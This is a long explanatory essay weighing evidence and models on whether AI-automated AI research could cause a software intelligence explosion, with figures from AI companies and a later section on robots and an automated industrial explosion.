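More efficient software might not help if experiments have to be large. Suppose a company sets aside as much compute for research as for its biggest training run. It can then run only one full-sized experiment, however efficient its software is, because it also uses every gain in efficiency to make its biggest model more capable. It could run a thousand experiments if tests at a thousandth of the size gave the right answer. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports evidence that the improvements most helpful to large models also take the most compute to find and check. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results from very small models, and that further research might produce better ways of doing so.

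A compute bottleneck could also leave room for a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson works through an example with a σ of about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress only about 30 times faster. This limit rules out a runaway explosion, but a month at that speed would still bring two and a half years of progress. The limit is very sensitive to σ, and in the same formula a σ of 0.5 would allow only a doubling of speed.

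One of Davidson's readers objected that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson replied in the comments on his essay that he found this persuasive and moved towards a higher σ, though he thought the objection weaker if research needs experiments close to the size of the largest models. The disagreement is mainly about how far the results of small experiments hold for the largest models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could investigate this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, much more cheaply, by asking managers what they could achieve with twice as much of each.

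### Data and lopsided progress

AI also needs data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got round this by having models learn from their own attempts, which a computer can check. Much of AI research can work the same way, because an AI can change a training method, run it, and see whether the resulting model improves. In biology, a computer can't check the answer like this when it depends on how cells or patients respond over weeks or years.

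This makes AI research one of the easier kinds of work for AI to speed up, but it also means that the gains might not spread to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help to find better algorithms from the broad abilities that most of the economy needs. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could sustain itself for some time and bring rapid progress in software and mathematics, while AI improved much more slowly at work whose quality is hard to score.

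Progress within software could be uneven too. If AI researchers can improve only one of two processes that each use half of a training run's compute, they can never cut the run's compute by more than half. Similarly, a program that already uses its chips at 50% of their theoretical capacity can at most double that utilization. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", periods in which AI progress accelerates and then stalls until AI can improve whatever is holding it back. An r above 1 during a spurt would therefore be weak evidence about progress in later years.

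### Training time, and why growth can't become infinite

Training a leading model can take three months or more, but in the table above, with an r of 2, the tenth doubling of efficiency takes eight days. To keep up that pace, either training runs would have to get shorter or progress would have to come from something else.

Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's report that better algorithms have always made training more efficient, so training runs and experiments could also get progressively shorter. That is possible, but if efficiency doubles, a company can either train the same model in half the time or put twice as much effective compute into the next one, not both in full. Developers can also keep improving a model after its main training, which is quicker, though nobody knows how far that can go.

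Ord shows that the length of each round matters more than it seems to in the standard model. That model treats improvement as continuous, so any gain in efficiency enlarges the workforce at once. If r stays above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of six months, software efficiency becomes infinite (a vertical asymptote) after about 20 and a half months. Hardly anyone expects this to happen in reality, and it is a sign that the model must stop working before then.

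In practice, an AI system has to finish building its successor before the successor can help. If each round of building takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity, however large each one is. Ord uses this argument to prove that growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the generation time, the length of one round, approaches zero.

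The rounds also have to shorten quickly enough. If they last a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, their total length still grows without limit, and there is no asymptote. But if they last two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, halving each time, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a case like this in 1985, in which AIs doing research keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If rounds shorten this way, the gains add up to infinity even if every round adds the same amount.

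Generation times probably can't shrink towards zero, but growth could still be very fast. Suppose an AI system's ability is 10 on some scale, and each round of improvement adds the square of the current level. Ability rises to 110, then 12,210, then about 149 million. If each round takes three months, ability grows about 15-million-fold in nine months, without a vertical asymptote.

Ord thinks AI progress is more likely to go through several phases. It begins at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles at a new, much faster exponential rate, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit.

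### Plausible, or extraordinary?

Chan and colleagues think a software intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of progress into months or less, is plausible. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, but consistent with a coherent route to an explosion. They also think the stakes are high enough for governments to prepare now. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and that productivity gains from automation are still too small to start an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that to start one, each additional point on an index of AI ability would have to raise research productivity by 15%, and that recent points have raised it by at most about 9%.

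The philosopher David Thorstad is much more sceptical. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) argues that the hypothesis needs extraordinary evidence, which its defenders have not supplied. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that resources and the laws of physics set limits. He adds that enormous increases in computing power have brought only modest gains in performance. He also points out that rapid growth often looks unstoppable before it ends. World population once grew so fast that a model published in 1960 projected it would become infinite in 2026, but forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

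His leading example of ideas getting harder to find is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of research on chips fell 18-fold, and companies kept up this pace only by spending far more on research. This shows that returns diminish, but not that they diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion, because a field can have steeply diminishing returns and still have an r well above 1. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. However, that figure comes from the crude method that overstated r for chess, and hardware takes far longer to improve than software.

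Thorstad's point about performance also depends on the scale used to measure it. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear growth in chess ratings. But chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds. Ord uses this example to show that nobody has settled which scale is right for intelligence. This is a problem for both sides, since it is just as hard to say what it would mean for an AI to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

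Thorstad's criticism of arguments that generalise from a single moment is stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to a next generation more than 10% better. He reasoned that Alan Turing was only slightly more able than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that Chalmers chose the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained, and that one early success can't show that returns will stay high over many rounds of improvement. Estimates of r have the same limitation, because they all describe a past in which people did the research. Ord reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, showing that without strong assumptions about the form of the relationship, no measurement over a limited period can establish whether growth will run away. If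 AI improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the growth rate kept rising at that pace, AI would improve about 310-fold in a year without ever heading for an asymptote.

Ord is also doubtful, though less firmly than Thorstad. He told Robert Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that recursive self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an explosion, but he still found one credible. He thought much depended on whether AI advances mainly through many small adjustments, which current models may be able to make, or through rare creative ideas, which he thought they had not yet shown they could produce. But he was impressed that AI had disproved a famous mathematical conjecture by connecting two areas that nobody had known were related.

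Part of the disagreement comes from considering explosions of different sizes. Thorstad disputes the claim that growth will continue until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A tenfold increase in the pace of research would be a much smaller change. On Chan's figures, it would take 8.5 doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of about 360 times. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient before reaching its limits. Those numbers are guesses, but even a millionfold gain would take about 20 doublings. So r would have to hold up for a little under half of them for AI research to reach ten times its present speed, as long as experiments and training runs could keep up.

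## Does the feedback loop have to wait for full automation?

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did every task in AI research. If the feedback loop can sustain itself while people still do some of those tasks, its critical point comes before AGI, and reaching AGI may not mark a discontinuity.

Karthik Tadepalli, of the AI policy research group GovAI, published a model of this situation in October 2026. Like Chan and colleagues, he doubts that many mediocre researchers, whether people or copies of an AI, can replace an outstanding one. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much work a given amount of computing yields on the tasks AI can already do.

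### Why each kind of progress stalls alone

Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI labour equal to 900 more researchers. Suppose also that AI can do 90% of the work, and that research tasks must be done in fixed proportions. The humans do the remaining 10%, and the company gets as much done as 1,000 human researchers would.

| | Share of work AI can do | AI labour | Research output |
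|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 900 | 1,000 |
| Only efficiency improves | 90% | 1,900 | 1,000 |
| Only capability improves | 95% | 900 | 1,000 |
| Both improve | 95% | 1,900 | 2,000 |

If only efficiency improves, the company has twice as much AI labour but no use for the extra, because its 100 people are already fully occupied with the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same AI labour is spread over more tasks, so each task gets less of it. The company still has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth because they add AI researchers when the number of chips is fixed.

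Output doubles only when AI labour grows and the share of work that only people can do shrinks. To double output again, the company needs AI labour of 3,900, and that share must fall from 5% to 2.5%. After ten doublings from the starting point, the share would be about 0.01%. It has to keep shrinking quickly, but it never has to reach zero.

The pace of progress depends on how much harder new ideas become to find, which Tadepalli measures in two ways. Efficiency returns are r applied to how efficiently AI does the tasks it can already do. Capability returns work the same way but count doublings of the ceiling set by human tasks. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace, so progress runs away only if both are above 1.

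In this model, no particular share of automation is the threshold for a runaway. A company whose AI does 60% of its research could be on a path to one if both kinds of progress are fast enough, while a company whose share stays at 99% could not.

### How close is AI to meeting both conditions?

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns of 1.07, meaning that the efficiency of AI software has doubled 1.07 times for each doubling of research staff at leading companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff about 2.4-fold.

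Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. He estimates how working hours are spread across tasks of different lengths from the times skilled people took on 96 METR tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. He counts only the 46% of time-horizon growth that he attributes to better software, since chips are fixed in his model. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

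Both central estimates are above 1, which would mean a runaway, but it would not happen if efficiency returns were about 6% lower. To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% is the share of simulations that produced a runaway when he drew the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. He warns that it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and he thinks data this noisy can't support a precise probability even if the model is right. The result depends most on how fast efficiency is improving. A runaway occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth. According to one of his sources, the computing needed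 to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.2-fold a year. According to another, training became only 2.6 times as efficient over the whole period from 2012 to 2023, excluding improvements that depend on the size of the model.

The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took people more than four hours, and Tadepalli fitted his central estimate to those 15. When he included tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the time horizon automated only about 30% of the remaining work, which alone would reduce capability returns to about 1.4. Assuming that research tasks can't replace one another at all would also reduce them to about 1.4, and both changes together would reduce them to about 0.5.

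These simulations also give a rough idea of how much full automation matters. If AI could do every task, human work would no longer impose a ceiling, and only the efficiency condition would remain. That condition held in 56% of the simulations, and both conditions held in 49%, so learning the last tasks would have changed the outcome in only about 7%. This suggests that whether the loop eventually runs away depends more on how fast AI becomes more efficient to run than on whether it learns the last few tasks. The comparison is tentative, because Tadepalli did not design the model for full automation and it leaves out the compute needed for experiments.

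### Is the loop self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would already keep accelerating if the numbers of researchers and chips stopped growing. They calculate that this would require each extra point on an index of AI ability to raise research productivity by about 15%, and that recent points have raised it by at most about 9%.

The 15% comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. AI gains about 6.5 points on it when software efficiency grows 2.7-fold. With an r of 1, research effort must grow as fast as efficiency to keep up the pace, so those 6.5 points must bring a 2.7-fold increase in research effort, or roughly 15% a point.

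Cunningham and colleagues get the 9% by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI did not speed up engineers at all at the start of this period. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. A self-sustaining loop would have needed a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

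Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and research needs more than labour. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would be only 2% to 4% per point.

However, an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

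These results are compatible with Tadepalli's. He asks whether the loop would eventually run away if recent rates of improvement continued, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong it is now. Feedback is weak while AI supplies little of the labour. For example, if a company has 100 human researchers and AI labour equal to another ten, doubling the AI labour adds 9% to the total. If the same company has AI labour equal to 900 researchers, doubling it adds 90%, provided AI can do enough of the tasks to use the extra labour.

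The change might also be hard to see at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that just above the threshold, gains build on one another so slowly that the process looks like ordinary acceleration. Hiring more researchers or buying more chips can speed up progress without making it self-sustaining. Rapid progress in AI ability is therefore poor evidence of whether the threshold has been crossed.

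### Software and chips together

Both calculations hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI can also help design chips. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek modelled software and hardware research together in an April 2026 working paper. One of their findings, as summarised by Chan and colleagues, is that if AI automated both kinds of research quickly enough, an intelligence explosion could happen in principle even though some tasks remained hard to automate.

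Two feedback loops that would each fade on their own can grow when combined. Suppose each gain in software leads to another software gain 0.7 times as large, and the same is true of chips. Separately, both loops would fade. But if each gain also leads to a gain 0.4 times as large in the other field, then equal gains in software and chips lead to further gains 1.1 times as large in both, and the combined loop grows.

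*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* applies the same reasoning to companies. If they learn enough from one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can pass the threshold even if no single company has. A regulator who examined each company separately could miss this.

Cunningham and colleagues add a financial loop, in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. They think this is already happening inside individual companies, although investors expecting future returns still fund much more of the spending than revenue does. The chip and financial loops are slower than the software loop because they depend on factories and data centres. They also face political obstacles. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

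### What AI companies have measured

Anthropic and OpenAI have published several measurements of how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic's results vary widely depending on what it counted.

| Measurement at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of approved code written by AI | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
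| Share of AI R&D work led by Claude | From about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August |
| Speed of research compared with having no AI | Much faster in August 2026, but probably not twice as fast |

The 26% covers work that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision. To calculate this share, Anthropic sorted its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. In Anthropic's September 2026 account, its own models supplied the ratings. As Tadepalli notes, the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks it counted as automated.

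The last row comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company also said it had become less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy for further improvement to show.

AI's share of the code is high because AI is good at writing code, but that is only part of the work. Arvind Narayanan estimated in a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, that coding and debugging made up perhaps a third of software engineering before AI agents. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If the same were true of AI research, an AI that wrote 80% of the code would be doing about 27% of the work. If the tasks had to stay in fixed proportions, the same staff could then do at most 1.4 times as much.

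AI may also write code that nobody would have bothered to write before, which gives people more to check. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

The share of R&D work is more informative because it is weighted by staff time. By the same arithmetic, if AI led 26% of the work, output could also increase at most 1.4-fold. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps people with the work they still lead, but these figures fit Anthropic's view that its research is not yet twice as fast. Even doubling the speed of research would not double the speed of AI progress if each improvement took more work to find than the last.

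OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a similar gap between activity and progress. Before June, the company's AI agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

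OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much working time produces 3.1 times as much science, as eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more compute than a year earlier, so it's hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. There is better evidence that agents removed one obstacle. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with experiments that had gone wrong, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

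Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. OpenAI published new ones in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which count only work that agents finished without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
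| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using as much as $23,000 of AI a day.

The 46% success rate covers only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, presumably ones they thought an agent had some chance of finishing, so it doesn't measure the share of research that AI can do. It also matters whether the failures are predictable. If agents always succeed at the same 46% of tasks, researchers can leave those tasks to them entirely, but if any task might fail, somebody has to check them all.

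Narayanan thinks the industry has paid too little attention to this difference. His team tested models released over about two years and found that their accuracy had risen sharply, while their reliability, which includes how consistently they succeed and how well they detect their own failures, had improved by only five to ten percentage points. Such slow progress would keep people in the loop even when AI could do almost every task, but not consistently.

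### Can AI judge what is worth trying?

The strongest doubt about capability concerns research judgment, which means choosing which problems to work on, which ideas deserve a large experiment, and when to give up. A researcher may spend few hours on these decisions, but a bad decision can waste months of everyone else's work.

In the keynote that AI as Normal Technology published, Narayanan argued that AI is still much better at tasks with verifiable results than at others. He thinks the phrase "recursive self-improvement" covers two very different achievements. In the first, a language model suggests many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", since researchers have long had programs that tune a model's settings by trial and error. In the second, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds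 of thousands of people worldwide whose ideas improve AI. He expects companies could achieve the first fairly soon, but that the second is a long way off.

Narayanan accepts that the first kind could greatly improve AI's speed and efficiency, because a computer can measure both. This concession matters because efficiency is the condition closer to failing in Tadepalli's model, and the one that automated trial and error would help most. Narayanan's objection applies to capability, which Tadepalli finds comfortably high. But Tadepalli measures capability with tasks that mostly have clear goals and automatic scoring, and he assumes that only a task's length determines whether AI can do it. If choosing a research direction is hard for some other reason, longer time horizons won't automate it, and his estimate of capability returns is too high.

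Some of the evidence supports Narayanan. When OpenAI classified what its agents wrote, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. But this shows what researchers delegate, which may be less than what AI could do, and planning would be a small share of the text anyway because a plan takes far fewer words than a program. METR found that none of the tests AI designed for it were useful, which is more direct evidence of poor judgment.

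Other evidence suggests judgment is improving. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. In November 2025, Claude did about as well as the human, at 51%. By April 2026 the figure was 64%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Much of research consists of such choices. But deciding what to do next within a project is easier to learn than deciding which project to start, because the results of such a decision usually arrive within hours or days.

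Chan and colleagues also cite research in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which ideas would work. In another project they describe, an automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops have lower standards than the conferences that host them, so this is stronger evidence of competence than of good taste.

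Narayanan also said that AI seemed nowhere near the "Eureka moments" in which scientists connect unrelated fields. That already looked too pessimistic in July, when Ord discussed a mathematical conjecture that AI had disproved by making such a connection. But a proof is easy to check, so the result doesn't show whether AI can recognise a promising idea when there is no quick way to test it.

The distinction between checkable work and judgment also explains only part of what AI can't do. A computer can test code that runs models for users, but OpenAI's agents usually failed to write it without help. GPT-6 also fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Some of what AI still can't do may therefore be difficult but ordinary engineering, which developers can train it on directly.

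Narayanan's team is working on a more demanding test. It gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem from a finished but unreleased paper, so the agents can't look up the answer. The people who wrote the paper, who have thought about the problem for months, judge the result.

AI might also need less judgment than people do. Human researchers choose ideas carefully partly because their time is scarce, but a company with millions of AI researchers could pursue many more. That works only if experiments require few resources. Cunningham and colleagues note that automated trial and error may quickly use up the easy improvements. But they also suggest that a system built only to do well on benchmarks might discover a much better way of learning, which would then help with broader skills such as judgment.

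If AI never acquired judgment, the loop could not accelerate research indefinitely, but it could still speed it up a great deal. Suppose 20% of research work depends on judgment and AI eventually does everything else. If tasks must be done in fixed proportions, the same number of people could produce at most five times as much research. If tasks can substitute for one another to the degree in Tadepalli's central estimate, the limit would be about 60 times.

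## Could an AI that does all digital work also do physical work?

The owners of AGI could also put its labour into robotics. If they couldn't, the number of human workers would still limit mining, building and manufacturing, however clever AI became. Binder argues that AGI would remove this limit, because an AI that can do every remote job can also run machines, and those machines can build more machines. He calls the result an industrial explosion, a rapid compounding growth of physical production that no longer needs human workers.

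### Why AGI might supply what robots lack

Remote work already requires a good deal of knowledge about the physical world. An animator has to know how bodies move, and a mechanical engineer has to know which parts will bend or jam. Binder thinks doing all remote work takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning. A system with those skills would need only motors and joints to do physical work.

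He adds that suitable machines have existed for a long time. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines can do skilled work when a person controls them. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others control submersibles to build underwater structures or robots to perform surgery. Companies still have to pay the operator, so they use remote control mainly where people can't go, but AGI could replace the operator.

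This argument is stronger than it first looks, because the strict definition of AGI covers every job a person can do at a computer. Steering a submersible remotely is one of those jobs, so an AI that can't do it isn't AGI.

But a remote operator is a low standard. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that operators of humanoid robots get no sense of force at the wrists, feel nothing through the fingers, and can do little with those fingers except open and close them. Holson guesses that they can place things to within one to three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. The definition therefore guarantees only that AGI could do the physical work people can do through existing robots. To do what people do with their own hands, it would have to control those robots better than any human operator,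 or help to design better ones.

### Touch, training data, reaction time and wear

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several industrial robots, thinks robots are held back by their lack of a human-like sense of touch. In an experiment he describes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long, although she could still see the match and feel forces in the rest of her hand. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and no robot hand has anything comparable.

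Brooks also thinks companies such as Tesla and Figure are collecting the wrong data. AI learned to handle speech and images from enormous numbers of recordings, which was possible because engineers had already worked out how to record sounds and pictures and play them back in a form people could understand. Nobody has a similar way to record and play back touch. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press. In September 2025 Brooks concluded that the first profitable humanoid robot with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

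Some of his evidence is out of date. To show how far robots had to go, he cited fifteen tasks, all easy for an eight-year-old, that Holson had proposed as a robot Olympics. Robots beat the challenge within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had assumed that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations, and Holson admitted that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

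Learning from demonstrations, though, requires somebody to guide the robot through a task hundreds of times, so it can't prepare the robot for a repair that nobody has seen before. Vision also fails when the robot can't see what it is handling, as in Brooks's example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag and finding the right object among several.

His argument is about how companies train robots now, so it only partly applies to AGI. A person can learn to drive an excavator without hundreds of demonstrations, and so could an AI that learned as efficiently as people do. An AGI could also design the missing touch sensors, but it would still have to wait for somebody to build and test each version.

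Reaction time is another difficulty, because a glass can slip from a robot's grip before a language model finishes reasoning. *Robot-Use Agents* reports long delays between commands when language models control robots, caused by slow reasoning and slow internet connections. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller, a separate program already trained to move the robot. This suggests using a slow model to decide what to do and a fast one to do it. But somebody has to train the fast model for each kind of body and movement, so a capable AI in a data centre doesn't automatically have the skills for physical work.

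Robots also have to withstand wear. Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, because nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry. In a debate with Cotra about how soon AI could manage without people, the journalist Timothy B. Lee similarly said that a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week would never pay for itself.

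Binder's figures show that a robot can be slow and clumsy as long as it lasts. A robot that costs $30,000 and does the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of working day and night. If it broke beyond repair after one week, it would have done only about $5,000 worth of work, compared with about $260,000 worth if it lasted a year. Even if it worked at half a person's speed and spent half its time charging or under repair, it would pay for itself in less than six months.

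Binder proposed changing the work to suit robots with weak hands. Amputees have farmed and welded with prostheses that are little more than two rigid fingers on a cable. A robot doesn't have to hold a drill if someone bolts the drill to its arm. Lee partly agreed, and imagined a world of cheap robots with bad hands in which every machine has bigger knobs. Such changes are easier to make in a new factory than in the crawl spaces where technicians connect fibre-optic cables.

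Safety is also a much smaller problem in a factory with no people in it than in a care home. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because the motors that keep it upright can swing its metal legs violently if it falls. A robot twice as tall needs at least eight times as much energy to move in the same way, so the safety record of small humanoids doesn't carry over to large ones.

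### What robots could do in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026) describes as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The model controlled Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot took metal brackets from bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them, succeeding 96% of the time. A second model tracked the overall job, while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

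DeepMind called this a proof of concept. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the company did not disclose how many attempts the robot made, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. Without those figures, we can't tell whether the robot was nearly as productive as a person. At a 96% success rate, 500 attempts in a shift would leave 20 failures for a person to fix.

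The robot also needed extra training for this one job. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of this training had brought large gains and that performance dropped only slightly on the real line (quoted in 宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). A few weeks is fast for robotics, but a new employee could probably learn to sort brackets in a morning.

Other tasks show how uneven robots' skills are. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives DeepMind's own results for the previous model, released in July. A robot with human-like hands succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, but only 36% of the time at screwing one in. It succeeded 44% of the time at tying a rubbish bag and 32% at using a dustpan.

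General-purpose language models are getting better at robotics too. In Anthropic's tests, newer models were much better than older ones at changing their strategy and at turning what they saw into suitable actions. This gives Binder's view some support, since companies don't build these models mainly to run robots. But the leading models still need a ready-made controller to run a humanoid robot.

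### How fast could machines build machines?

Binder next asks how fast production could grow if robots and AI could do every job. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These tables record what every industry buys from every other. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into a given amount of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry uses. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

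Binder uses the US government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, to calculate the fastest rate at which all the necessary industries could grow together without any running short of supplies. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate for an economy that makes all its own inputs, which in an automated economy include the workers.

A simplified example shows why automation would make such a difference. Suppose an economy's factories, power stations and robots are worth $100 billion. In a year they produce another $75 billion worth, after supplying one another with materials and replacing whatever wears out. The economy grows by 75% a year and doubles in about 15 months if all of this goes into expansion, but grows by only 3% if people consume all but $3 billion of it.

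Today's economy is more like the second case. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Investing much more would achieve little, because nobody would be available to staff the new factories. Once companies can manufacture workers, they can reinvest most of their output.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which sets out Binder's calculation in detail, shows how the doubling time depends on the assumptions.

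| Assumptions | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| Free labour, factories working today's hours | 1.1 years |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 1.2 years |
| Robots and computing at ten times that cost | Just over 2 years |
| Estimated cost, factories at emergency capacity | 0.9 years |
| The same, with costlier mining and energy and with construction delays | 1.2 years |
| The same, with part of the output going to consumption | 2.2 years |

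Binder's essay summarises this as output doubling roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If people consumed half of the output, both output and the supply of goods to people would double every 20 months. These figures measure physical quantities, not GDP, because prices would change so much that GDP would mean little. They also assume no new inventions.

The essay says that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without affecting growth much, but in the table this raises the doubling time from 1.2 years to more than two. The cost of computing is especially uncertain. Binder assumes that replacing a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would let a single server do the work of more than a hundred employees. Restrepo's range for the brain is 10 to 1,000 times higher. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth a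 lot, but expects computing to get cheaper soon. If costs fell fourfold a year, the thousandfold gap would close in about five years.

One of Binder's readers also doubted that chip production could double every year, because the most advanced chips depend on a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder replied that chips make up only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail, and that the problem might not show up in his tables because they group chip factories into a larger industry.

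He is less worried about raw materials. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its costs would do little harm. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

If people remained in charge, their unmet demand would be enough to absorb at least the first few doublings of output. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

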